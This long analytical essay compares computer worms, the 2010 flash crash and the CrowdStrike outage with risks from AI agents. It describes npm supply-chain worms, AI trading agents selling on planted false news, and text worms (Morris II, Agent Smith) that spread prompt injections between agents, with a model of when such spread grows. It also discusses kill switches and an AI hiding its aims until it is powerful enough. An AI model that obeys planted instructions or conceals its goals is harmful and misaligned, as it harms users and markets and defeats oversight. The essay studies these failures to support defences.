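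It can be reasonable to delay installing a patch. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) point out in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* that an administrator has to weigh the risk of installing a faulty patch too soon against the risk of being attacked before patching. The first OpenSSL fix closed the dangerous hole but gave attackers an easy way to crash a server, and the developers had to issue a corrected version ten days after the announcement. Four weeks after the announcement, fewer than 5% of the servers had the corrected version.

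Partial patching slows a worm but doesn't stop it. If owners had patched two-thirds of the machines Slammer infected, 25,000 would have remained vulnerable. Based on the growth rate researchers measured, infections would then have doubled every 18 seconds instead of every 6. By the growth equation, the worm would have reached 90% of the remaining machines in about five minutes instead of two. The patches would have protected 50,000 machines, but owners of the rest would still have had no time to react.

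### Protection that was already switched on

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company soon paused work on Windows to train its programmers and check existing code. This could not quickly help people who already had the old software, and a year later Slammer spread through a product released in 2000.

Turning on the Windows firewall by default probably did more against scanning worms than any other change. Windows XP came with a firewall, a program that can refuse connections the computer did not ask for, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that the firewall would have shielded. A year later, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, an update that switched the firewall on and pressed users to accept automatic updates.

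A firewall reduces the number of vulnerable hosts a worm can reach, which lowers the worm's growth rate K. If firewalls block uninvited connections to nine in ten vulnerable machines, a random-scanning worm spreads a tenth as fast and has only a tenth as many machines to infect. Firewalls can do this even for undiscovered flaws, so they can work without advance warning. Automatic updates require a patch, but they protect machines whose owners would never have read the security advisory.

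Service Pack 2 also added memory protection against buffer overflows. The processor could block anything stored in an area meant for data from running, including instructions an attacker had inserted. Later versions of Windows placed programs at unpredictable positions in memory, so a worm could no longer find what it needed at a fixed address. If there are 256 possible positions, a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Attackers found ways around both protections, for instance by stringing together pieces of code already in memory, but these took more work.

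These defaults did not fully stop Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. The firewall normally blocked the attack, but many offices had opened the firewall so that their computers could share files. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and copied themselves to USB sticks, and the worm infected millions of computers in all. WannaCry also got in through file sharing about eight and a half years later.

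The decline of scanning worms after 2004 suggests that defaults may have achieved more than alerts, but the timing alone can't settle the question because other things changed in the same years. Home routers became common, and most of them also block uninvited connections. Criminals increasingly wanted to steal money or rent out infected machines, and a worm that clogs the internet attracts too much attention to be a good tool for either.

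Rescorla's data are better evidence, because they compare servers that faced the same flaw and had the same patch. At Verio, a large hosting company, 15% of the servers were still vulnerable after 27 days, compared with 71% of servers in groups of four or fewer. Another hosting company, Alabanza, fixed nothing until the worm appeared and then fixed everything. When one organisation decides for many machines, as with defaults, the result no longer depends on each owner reading a notice. But a bad decision also affects all of the machines, as it did at Alabanza for six weeks.

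Alerts prompted about 40% of the administrators to act before Slapper, and hosting companies needed them as much as anyone. But owners could have closed the OpenSSL hole by changing one setting, and at most ten of the 891 servers had that change at any time. Rescorla thinks this was mainly because more than 90% of the vendors' notices didn't mention the setting. On balance, the evidence favours defaults over alerts, because about a third of the servers were still exposed even after a clear alert and a real worm.

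### An update that crashed 8.5 million machines

Automatic updates can spread a mistake as quickly as a repair. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million machines. That averages about 109,000 machines for each minute the file was available, more than were counted as infected in the entire Slammer outbreak.

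CrowdStrike's file held data for recognising new kinds of attack. It caused the company's software to check 21 values when only 20 were available, so the software tried to read one that was not there. The software ran inside the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the others one by one, often by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some took days to recover.

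A faulty CrowdStrike update, rather than an attacker, crashed machines belonging to organisations that had paid for protection and kept it up to date. Postponing the update for two hours would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike's testing program had wrongly passed the file, and the company then released it everywhere at once. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines and could then have halted the release. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they received such files.

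Staging takes time, so companies are tempted to skip it for data about new attacks. But the delay matters little when a patch comes out well before any worm. A one-day delay would use up about 3% of a month's warning, and most of the administrators Rescorla studied took much longer than a day to act.

### Worms that spread through software packages

Fourteen months after the outage, a worm briefly infected several software packages that CrowdStrike published for other programmers. Programmers build much of their software from packages of ready-made code, which they download from public collections such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 16 September that the worm, called Shai-Hulud, had infected at least 187 npm packages.

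When a developer installed an infected package, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for credentials, the secret keys that let programs log in to other services. If it found a key for publishing on npm, the worm listed the packages the developer could change, added itself to them and published new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could start the cycle again. The worm also posted the stolen credentials publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

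Shai-Hulud spread without needing a software flaw like those Slammer and WannaCry exploited. The install script and the publishing key both worked as designed, so vendors had nothing to patch. Firewalls that block uninvited connections didn't help either, because people chose to install the packages.

A new version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared in November 2025. CyberScoop reported almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed GitHub code repositories in less than 24 hours. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* gave a higher package count and reported that the worm erased the user's home directory if it could not spread further.

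The attacks in 2026 were faster. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from one project, TanStack, within six minutes, according to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had found infected versions of 169 npm packages. The worm's source code became public the next day, and others soon copied it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in June after a worm called Miasma planted malware in them that targeted AI coding agents. Miasma got in with credentials stolen earlier, so removing an infected package is not enough if the credentials it stole still work.

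On 4 August attackers took over the account of a developer behind keyv, a package downloaded about 127 million times a week, and used it to start a worm called ChainDrop. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave about three times as many. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, not a count of victims. The infected versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The attackers had put their code into the genuine project and let its normal release system build it, so the record was accurate even though the package was malicious.

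Even known malicious code kept getting past defences. In September, researchers found a Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases, although others had already documented it (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). In October, a worm spread through the official package of the company Tensorlake. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) warned that cancelling a stolen key, the standard first response to a theft, could trigger the destruction of the victim's files. Marcus Hutchins had briefly feared that he had set off WannaCry's encryption by registering its domain, but in the Tensorlake case the defenders' own action really could do harm. By then, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) could fairly describe such attacks as ordinary.

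npm's operators responded by changing a default, much as Microsoft had in 2004. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the next version of the installation program would no longer run packages' install scripts unless the developer had approved them. It came out on 8 July, according to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. ChainDrop appeared less than four weeks later, which says little about the new default, since developers who had not upgraded were still running scripts automatically. The default also leaves some routes open. Developers may approve a package that later turns malicious, and malicious code can run when someone uses the package, even if nothing ran during installation.

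Trent also describes a built-in "cooldown" in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, which makes it wait before adopting a new version. Researchers often find an infected version within hours, so a short wait could stop the worm from spreading. Suppose each infected developer would normally pass the worm to four others before npm removed the bad versions. If more than three-quarters of developers waited until after the removal, each infected developer would infect fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak would die out.

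A developer who waits a week before installing each new version is safer from package worms but exposed for a week longer to any flaw the new version fixes. Exempting security fixes from the wait would solve this, but an attacker who controls a genuine package could then label an infected version as a security fix.

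## AI agents in markets and networks

An AI agent can place orders like a trading program, but it also acts on text that strangers may have written, which exposes it to something like a worm. Ordinary investors already use such agents. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026.

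A trading agent typically passes the latest prices and news to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and the model decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design, took more than 240 seconds to reach one decision even in its fastest setup. High-frequency traders react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. One agent is therefore hardly quicker than a person, and the danger comes from hundreds of agents reaching the same decision within the same few minutes.

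### Fifteen designs without an outside limit

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, chosen from 127 candidate papers. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None described both recording a news item's source and checking the item against a second one. Code had been released for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. The code for one design, QuantAgent, lacked both the risk-control agent and the stop-loss that its paper described.

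A limit set only by instructing the model is weak, because the model may misjudge the situation and a planted message may override the instruction. The checks that US rules require of brokers would still apply to an agent's orders, but they are meant to catch mistaken or oversized orders. An order to sell 300 shares looks ordinary even when hundreds of other agents are sending the same one.

None of the released code can send an order to a broker, so the review is direct evidence only of what researchers leave out of their designs, and indirect evidence about commercial products. The designs are also similar. Twelve of the 15 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and 14 read news, so one false story could reach nearly all of them.

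### How three models read false news

Wang and Saxena tested three more recent models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, to see how agents might react to a false story. Each model managed 300 shares and was given each of 108 market situations three times. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the previous five minutes. Half of the situations included one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report was included, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

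Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its shares were already worth less than it had paid. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release about the company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they were given it. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account erased $136 billion in market value within minutes. Given that tweet, Luna nearly always held its shares, usually with a note that the report needed confirmation.

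Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases, apparently because it remembered the 2013 hoax but could not judge whether a new report was false.

### Four hundred agents and one headline

Wang and Saxena then put agents that decided like these models into a simulated market, where a single stock worth $100 a share traded for an hour. Whenever the price fell below $100, ordinary investors, called value traders, bought 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. The researchers counted a drop to at least 5% below the stock's value as a flash crash.

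The value traders' rule makes it possible to estimate a fall by hand. If somebody steadily sells s shares a second, the price drops until the value traders buy at the same rate, so the gap in dollars is

gap = s / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which gives a calculated gap of $2.50, or 2.5%. The gap in the simulation was 2.6%. The same calculation gives a 9.2% fall in price for a larger program, which sold 220,000 shares in five minutes to imitate the crash of 2010, and the price in the simulation also fell by 9.2%.

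Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, but they sell within about four minutes instead of ten. The false headline reached 14 in 15 of them. If all the agents it reached sell, they sell 467 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of 5.8%. The average fall in the simulation was about 9.6%, and the market crashed in every run.

The extra fall probably comes from the agents' habit of selling everything in one order. When several orders of 300 shares arrive close together, they push the price well below its average path before the value traders can respond. The results for 200 agents support this explanation. The formula gives a fall of only 2.9%, but with DeepSeek's decisions the market crashed in 92% of runs. It never crashed when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 400 agents, splitting the orders prevented no crashes. This is consistent with the formula,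 which gives a fall of more than 5% even for a smooth sale.

The agents could also deepen a crash that something else had started. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall modelled on the 2010 flash crash grew from 9.2% to 17.3%, because those agents sold once they were losing money. With Gemini agents it grew to 10.8%, and with Luna agents it did not change. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions more often, every 60 seconds, they sold earlier in the fall and the price dropped by 35.9%.

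### Halts that worked and halts that did not

Limit Up-Limit Down, the price bands that US exchanges apply to individual stocks, did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still dropped 8.2%.

Wang and Saxena had more success with controls on the agents themselves. An automatic halt blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually fast within one minute. A loss limit stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3%, and also capped each agent's holding at 300 shares. A source check let an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

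| Protection | False headline | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The loss limit works only if it makes the agent stop trading. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells an agent's shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, just as stop-loss orders triggered one another in 2010.

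The source check did not protect against a falling price, and it had to work for almost every agent to stop the headline from crashing the market. When it failed for 200 of the 800 agents, the headline still caused a crash in at least 80% of runs, as expected from the earlier result for 200 agents. Checking the name on a story would also not be enough, because the real hoaxes came through a news agency's account, a press-release service and accounts marked as verified.

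The automatic halt also went off when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own purchases moved the price. At ten minutes each, those halts would keep the Gemini agents out of the market for about 24 minutes per hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to about 15 minutes and still prevented the crashes. A firm that trades all day would probably mind these interruptions, though an investor who checks the account once a week might not.

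### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulated share was thinly traded. Selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes moved the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is only about 1% of the accounts Robinhood reported, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and make decisions the way a single model does.

Real agents also do not all make decisions at the same interval. When the researchers gave each agent its own interval, from one minute to ten, the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents but in 97% of runs with 600. This roughly tripled the number of agents needed to crash the market nearly every time, since 200 had nearly always been enough before. Giving the agents different investing styles also reduced crashes, but only in smaller groups. The market crashed in 4% of runs with 200 such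 agents and in every run with 400.

Some of the findings depend on few answers, because the researchers asked each model only nine times about each kind of situation and then treated those answers as fixed odds. When they redrew the answers at random, the 17.3% fall changed little, ranging from about 15.8% to 18.1%. But when 800 Gemini agents met a moderate selling program, the share of runs that crashed ranged from none to all, so that result means little. To check the headline result, the researchers had Luna make a new decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, at prices the agents had already moved. The market crashed in 14 of 15 such runs.

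The simulated value traders always had the correct value of the share and never stopped buying. Buyers in 2010 lacked that certainty and many left the market, so a real fall could be deeper than the simulated one. But real markets also have other participants who might buy from the agents at a small discount, which could limit the fall. Wang and Saxena found no study that measured how far hijacked AI agents can move a market where other AI agents trade, and their own simulation did not include hijacked agents.

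### Infection, and harm that spreads without it

Wang and Saxena distinguish two ways harm can spread through a group of agents. In an infection, a message takes control of an agent and makes it send the message on, much as Slammer made each infected server send out copies of the worm. In what they call propagation without compromise, the agents spread harm without anyone having taken control of them. For example, one agent's sales lower a price, other agents see the lower price and sell for their own reasons, and their sales lower it further.

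Cutting off infected machines can slow a worm, but in a falling market there may be no infected agent to find. A false legal citation can also spread without one, as lawyers copy it from one another's filings in good faith. Wang and Saxena conclude that only controls on the channel, such as a trading halt or a rule that lawyers must check citations, can stop this kind of spread.

Their own results suggest that this claim is too strong. The agents that sold on an unsourced report were working as designed, but they did not have to sell. Luna usually waited for confirmation of the Associated Press tweet, and the tweet had no effect on a simulated market of Luna agents. Better judgement in the agents can therefore also stop harm from spreading. But Luna sold on the Emulex release every time, so better judgement is not a reliable safeguard on its own.

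### Worms made of text

Researchers have so far studied the infection of AI agents mainly in the laboratory. In 2024 they demonstrated Morris II, a piece of text in an e-mail that made AI e-mail assistants leak data and forward the same text to others. In the Agent Smith experiment, a single manipulated image spread through a simulated population of up to a million agents as they talked in pairs, eventually affecting almost all of them. In a third experiment, Prompt Infection, a prompt passed from agent to agent within one system. These experiments show that text or images can spread like a worm, but they do not measure how far such a worm would spread among commercial products with their own defences.

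Slammer depended on one programming error, so a patch could permanently protect a computer from it. A text worm depends on a model following instructions, which is also what makes the model useful. Defences can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's message, but Wang and Saxena cite work in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

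Filters can still help. Morris II's developers built one that caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. For an assistant that reads 200 harmless e-mails a day, that would mean about three false alarms, which its owner could probably tolerate. The tests did not establish how well the filter would work against a worm written to avoid it.

False information can also spread between agents without any planted instruction. Wang and Saxena cite work in which manipulated knowledge spread in this way through groups of agents and stayed in the document stores the agents consult. A filter that looks for self-copying text would probably miss such information.

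### When one compromised agent starts an outbreak

Whether an infection grows depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Wang and Saxena estimate this number, R, as

R = k · p

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader obeys the message and passes it on. If R is below 1, the infection dies out. The simulated quarantine of Code Red had to meet the same condition.

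The values for p come from published tests of how often a model obeys instructions planted in material it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of three leading models in one test, obeyed them in 10.7% of cases. With nine readers per message, R is 9 × 0.107, or 0.963. An infection then dies out, but it reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.963), or about 27 agents, including the first. With ten readers, R is 1.07 and the infection can keep growing.

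Even above the threshold, many infections die out by chance in the first few steps. Let q be the chance that an infection starting from one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the k readers must either ignore the message or start a chain that itself dies out, so

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

With 10 readers the solution is about 0.86, which leaves a 14% chance of a lasting outbreak, and the number of newly infected agents doubles only about every ten steps. With 20 readers the chance of a lasting outbreak rises to 85%, and the number of newly infected agents doubles every step. The length of a step depends on how often the agents read their messages, so the formula alone isn't enough to work out how much time there is to react.

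The figure of 10.7% is probably too high for this purpose, because the test counted agents that obeyed a planted instruction, whether or not they would have passed it on. If only half of them passed it on, it would take 19 readers to bring R above 1. But attackers who adapt to a model succeed much more often. In another test, such attacks worked against GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 93%. At those rates, two readers are enough to bring R above 1.

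The formula also assumes that agents respond independently and that each message reaches agents who have not seen it. Agents built on the same model do not respond independently, because a message that works on one will probably work on most of the others. In a small closed group, an infection soon runs out of agents who have not seen the message.

Because only the product of k and p matters, halving the number of readers (k) helps as much as halving the chance that each one obeys (p). A platform can limit the number of readers without making any model safer. If every agent in a group reads every post, k grows with the group, and when p is 10.7%, any group of more than ten agents is above the threshold.

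### The Bank of England's changing view

Central bankers worry mainly about agents that react alike. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, warned that trading agents might collude or make shocks worse, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* But in October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

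The Bank's tone changed in 2026. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". In June its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, warned in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She added that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

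Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned again in November of collusion, volatility and a threat to liquidity. Later that month, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of agents.

Professional trading firms have so far given agents little freedom and have moved more slowly than Robinhood's customers. The Bank of England (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI. Breeden, citing an industry standards body's review of practice, said in June that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. That makes a crash caused by banks' own agents seem unlikely soon,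 though Breeden warned that this could change quickly.

The Bank's warnings describe how a failure might happen but not when, and no AI agent is known to have caused a market-wide crash. The warnings are still easier to act on than the 2002 forecast of very fast worms. A broker can put a loss limit on its customers' agents now, which would be useful even if the warnings turned out to be wrong.

### Proposals for stopping agents

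Breeden suggested examining safeguards such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to test which features make agents herd. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

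A kill switch at an exchange might have to stop all traders, because the exchange cannot always tell from an order whether a person or a language model chose it. A switch at the broker could stop only the AI agents, provided that every broker had one. Many firms are not ready for either approach. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

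In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose halts for agents outside financial markets as well. They imagine large numbers of agents trading services with one another inside a controlled online market. Monitoring software would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over most of the computing power. The system would first raise costs or limit the rate of requests for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity.

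With a graded response, false alarms do less harm because a mistake may slow only one part of the system. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that stopping one agent is not enough if it has already handed work to others, so the system would have to track every task an agent passes on. It would also need a safe way to resume work after a mistaken stop.

They would allow full activity to resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That rule could be hard to follow. The Chicago exchange's 2010 pause ended without requiring anyone to understand the crash, and investigators never found a single cause for the 2014 Treasury event. A market of agents that waited for an explanation might stay closed for a long time, and its owners would then be tempted to restart it without one.

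The proposal also depends on keeping the agents inside the controlled market. Agents on the open internet can reach one another in many ways without passing through anything like an exchange's matching engine. Tomašev and colleagues accept that containing agents conflicts with making them useful, since agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so can also let harm out.

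In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) doubt that any halt can deal with the worst cases. The two economists, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, start from the fact that many agents may run on the same model. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day and practically never more than 30. If a fault in a shared model makes them all fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, adding more agents doesn't make the bad day less severe.

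Nagaraj and Lee also prove that monitoring and intervention cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster while the system is running. This follows almost directly from their assumption that no review can catch the irreversible action in time. How much the result matters depends on how much of the harm is irreversible. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, but nobody can recall private data once an agent has sent it to a stranger. For irreversible harm, they recommend acting before a failure happens, by limiting how many agents depend on any one model.

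## What the precedents are taken to show about AI

Writers on AI have used the 2010 flash crash to argue for automatic safeguards, human safeguards, limits on how AI agents interact, and caution about autonomous weapons. An early example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people.

Bostrom drew three lessons from the crash. First, simple programs can combine to produce effects that nobody expected. Second, a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as the selling program did when it treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. Third, because some failures happen too fast for people to respond, safeguards must be in place beforehand and run automatically, like the Chicago exchange's Stop Logic. But he called the story a digression, because the programs were not very intelligent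 and the threat from superintelligent machines would be "fundamentally different". He did not offer the crash as evidence that advanced AI would turn against people.

A 2015 article in Defense One drew nearly the opposite lesson by comparing the crash with a September 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. The article concluded that a person in the decision-making process can serve as a "human circuit breaker". Both lessons can be right. Hesitation made everyone safer in 1983 because the danger was a response to a false alarm, whereas losses in the E-mini market grew while people hesitated. Human approval is a good safeguard for an action that can wait, but a process already out of control needs an automatic halt.

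In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues argue that people had so little time to respond because competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than their human overseers. They therefore expect more such instability in systems with more fast-moving AI agents. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie use the crash as a small example of what they call a decisive failure, in which connected systems pass a tipping point and collapse before people can respond.

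Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, puts more weight on the years before the crash. Automated trading took years to spread through the market, which then collapsed in minutes. Chin concludes that AI could cause a sudden disaster without a sudden jump in its abilities, if people had gradually come to depend on it. This reading fits the record well, because the E-mini market had come to rely on fast firms with no duty to keep buying, and that weakness did its damage only when the selling continued.

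In the 2010 flash crash, software paused the trading, and prices recovered without any official stepping in. Some retellings wrongly credit people with the recovery. Grey and Segerie write that human intervention restored stability, and Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, says it recovered the lost $1 trillion. Readers of these accounts could conclude that people can step in during such a failure, but the case mostly supports preparing for one.

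### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the lesson of the crash to combat. He fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before commanders can stop it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he points out that markets have an outside regulator who can halt trading for everyone, whereas war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

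Militaries already let machines fire on their own in narrow cases, such as a US Navy warship's automatic mode for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for the crew to respond. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said he expected such uses to grow, though it might take several decades before large-scale war became too fast for humans to control. He sees the same competitive pressure as in trading, since an enemy that makes worse but faster decisions may force the other side to speed up.

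The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that military AI could have a version of the circuit breakers used for single shares. A trading halt stops buyers and sellers at the same moment, but a military that built a halt into only its own weapons would be exposed while they were paused. The idea is more promising in a crisis between states that both want to avoid war, especially if each can check that the other has paused.

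### An argument in four steps

Together with the record of past failures, these uses suggest an argument that none of the writers makes in full:

1. Automated systems can do most of their harm before people understand what is happening.
2. Only a halt prepared in advance acts in time.
3. Small failures come before large ones.
4. Institutions learn from the small failures in time to prevent the large one.

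The claims about speed and halts are a reason to build safeguards now. The claims about small failures imply that people will have the chance and the motive to prepare, which is a reason for optimism.

The claim about speed applies well to harm that AI does through computers. Slammer needed no intelligence to spread faster than its victims could respond, and Grey and Segerie describe possible "flash attacks", in which AI breaks into systems before defenders can respond. The claim applies less well to harm that depends on factories, laboratories or vehicles, where some steps take days however quickly a machine plans them. Harm can also occur before people understand it because it is hidden, as Stuxnet's was.

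Machine-speed failures can sometimes be stopped or reversed without a halt prepared in advance. Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry by buying a domain name, though he was lucky that he could. In 2024 a typing error in the ride-hailing company Lyft's earnings report multiplied an expected gain by ten, and trading programs helped push the shares up about 60% in after-hours trading. Frazier reports that the price fell back once people noticed the mistake. These cases are weak grounds for relying on unprepared responses, because other mistakes may be harder to recognise and other worms harder to switch off.

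Whether a prepared halt is possible for AI depends on who runs the system. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off every user at once, much as an exchange can stop its matching engine. Nobody can do that to a model that people have downloaded. Tomašev and colleagues would also let some automatic overseers interrupt agents, because such overseers could react at superhuman speed and because a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers.

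Hammond and colleagues suggest other measures that regulators could require, such as limiting how many agents interact, controlling when models are updated and returning agents to an earlier strategy when their behaviour crosses a threshold. The last measure needs testing in advance, because going back to an earlier version can spread the fault it is meant to remove, as happened when Knight Capital's staff returned seven working servers to their old code.

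The claim that small failures come first holds for most of the precedents, but thousands of mini flash crashes gave no usable sign of when a large one would come. The claim is weakest for an AI system that conceals its aims. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and shows different priorities once it is powerful enough. Such a system would have reason to avoid small failures, because each one might expose it.

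Chin therefore chooses a different precedent for a sudden loss of control, the September 1973 coup in which Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende. Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, and Chin suggests that an AI takeover, like a conspiracy, might give very few detectable signs. The coup is a doubtful example of a failure without warning, though, because a tank regiment had tried and failed to overthrow Allende in June 1973, although this smaller failure did not save his government.

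### What the Patriot operators learned

Even when small failures are visible and relevant, institutions may not learn enough from them. Scharre's example is the US Army's Patriot air defence system. In training, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft, and the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many exercises. An official task force later wrote that it was puzzled why this known fault had never led to a robust fix.

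On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The human operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. The Army then kept Patriot systems on standby so that they could not fire automatically. Nine days later, an operator saw a false missile track and switched a battery to "ready". Because the battery was in automatic mode, the switch caused it to fire, shooting down a US Navy jet and killing the pilot. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign hit friendly aircraft.

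The Army eventually corrected the problems, but years of harmless failures in training had not been enough to make it do so, and the first precaution after a fatal failure still left another way for the system to fail. Scharre adds that operators could at least regain control after each mistake, which kept one accident from turning into many.

Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn by trial and error from a catastrophe it never recovered from. If institutions need five serious failures before they fix an underlying weakness, and each failure has a 1% chance of being irreversible, they have about a 95% chance of recovering from all five. If each failure has a 10% chance of being irreversible, that falls to about 59%. The real numbers are unknown, and the chance of an irreversible failure would probably rise as AI systems became more capable, so past recoveries are weak evidence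 of how many more failures humanity could recover from.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the flash crash did too little lasting harm to be a precedent for catastrophe. Prices recovered the same afternoon, and exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. Chin concedes that the crash killed no one and took away nobody's autonomy. Grey and Segerie note that a market crash affects only money, while automated weapons could kill people before anyone intervened. The objection is sound when the crash is used to show how bad an AI failure could get, but it does not weaken the evidence about how fast automated systems can fail.

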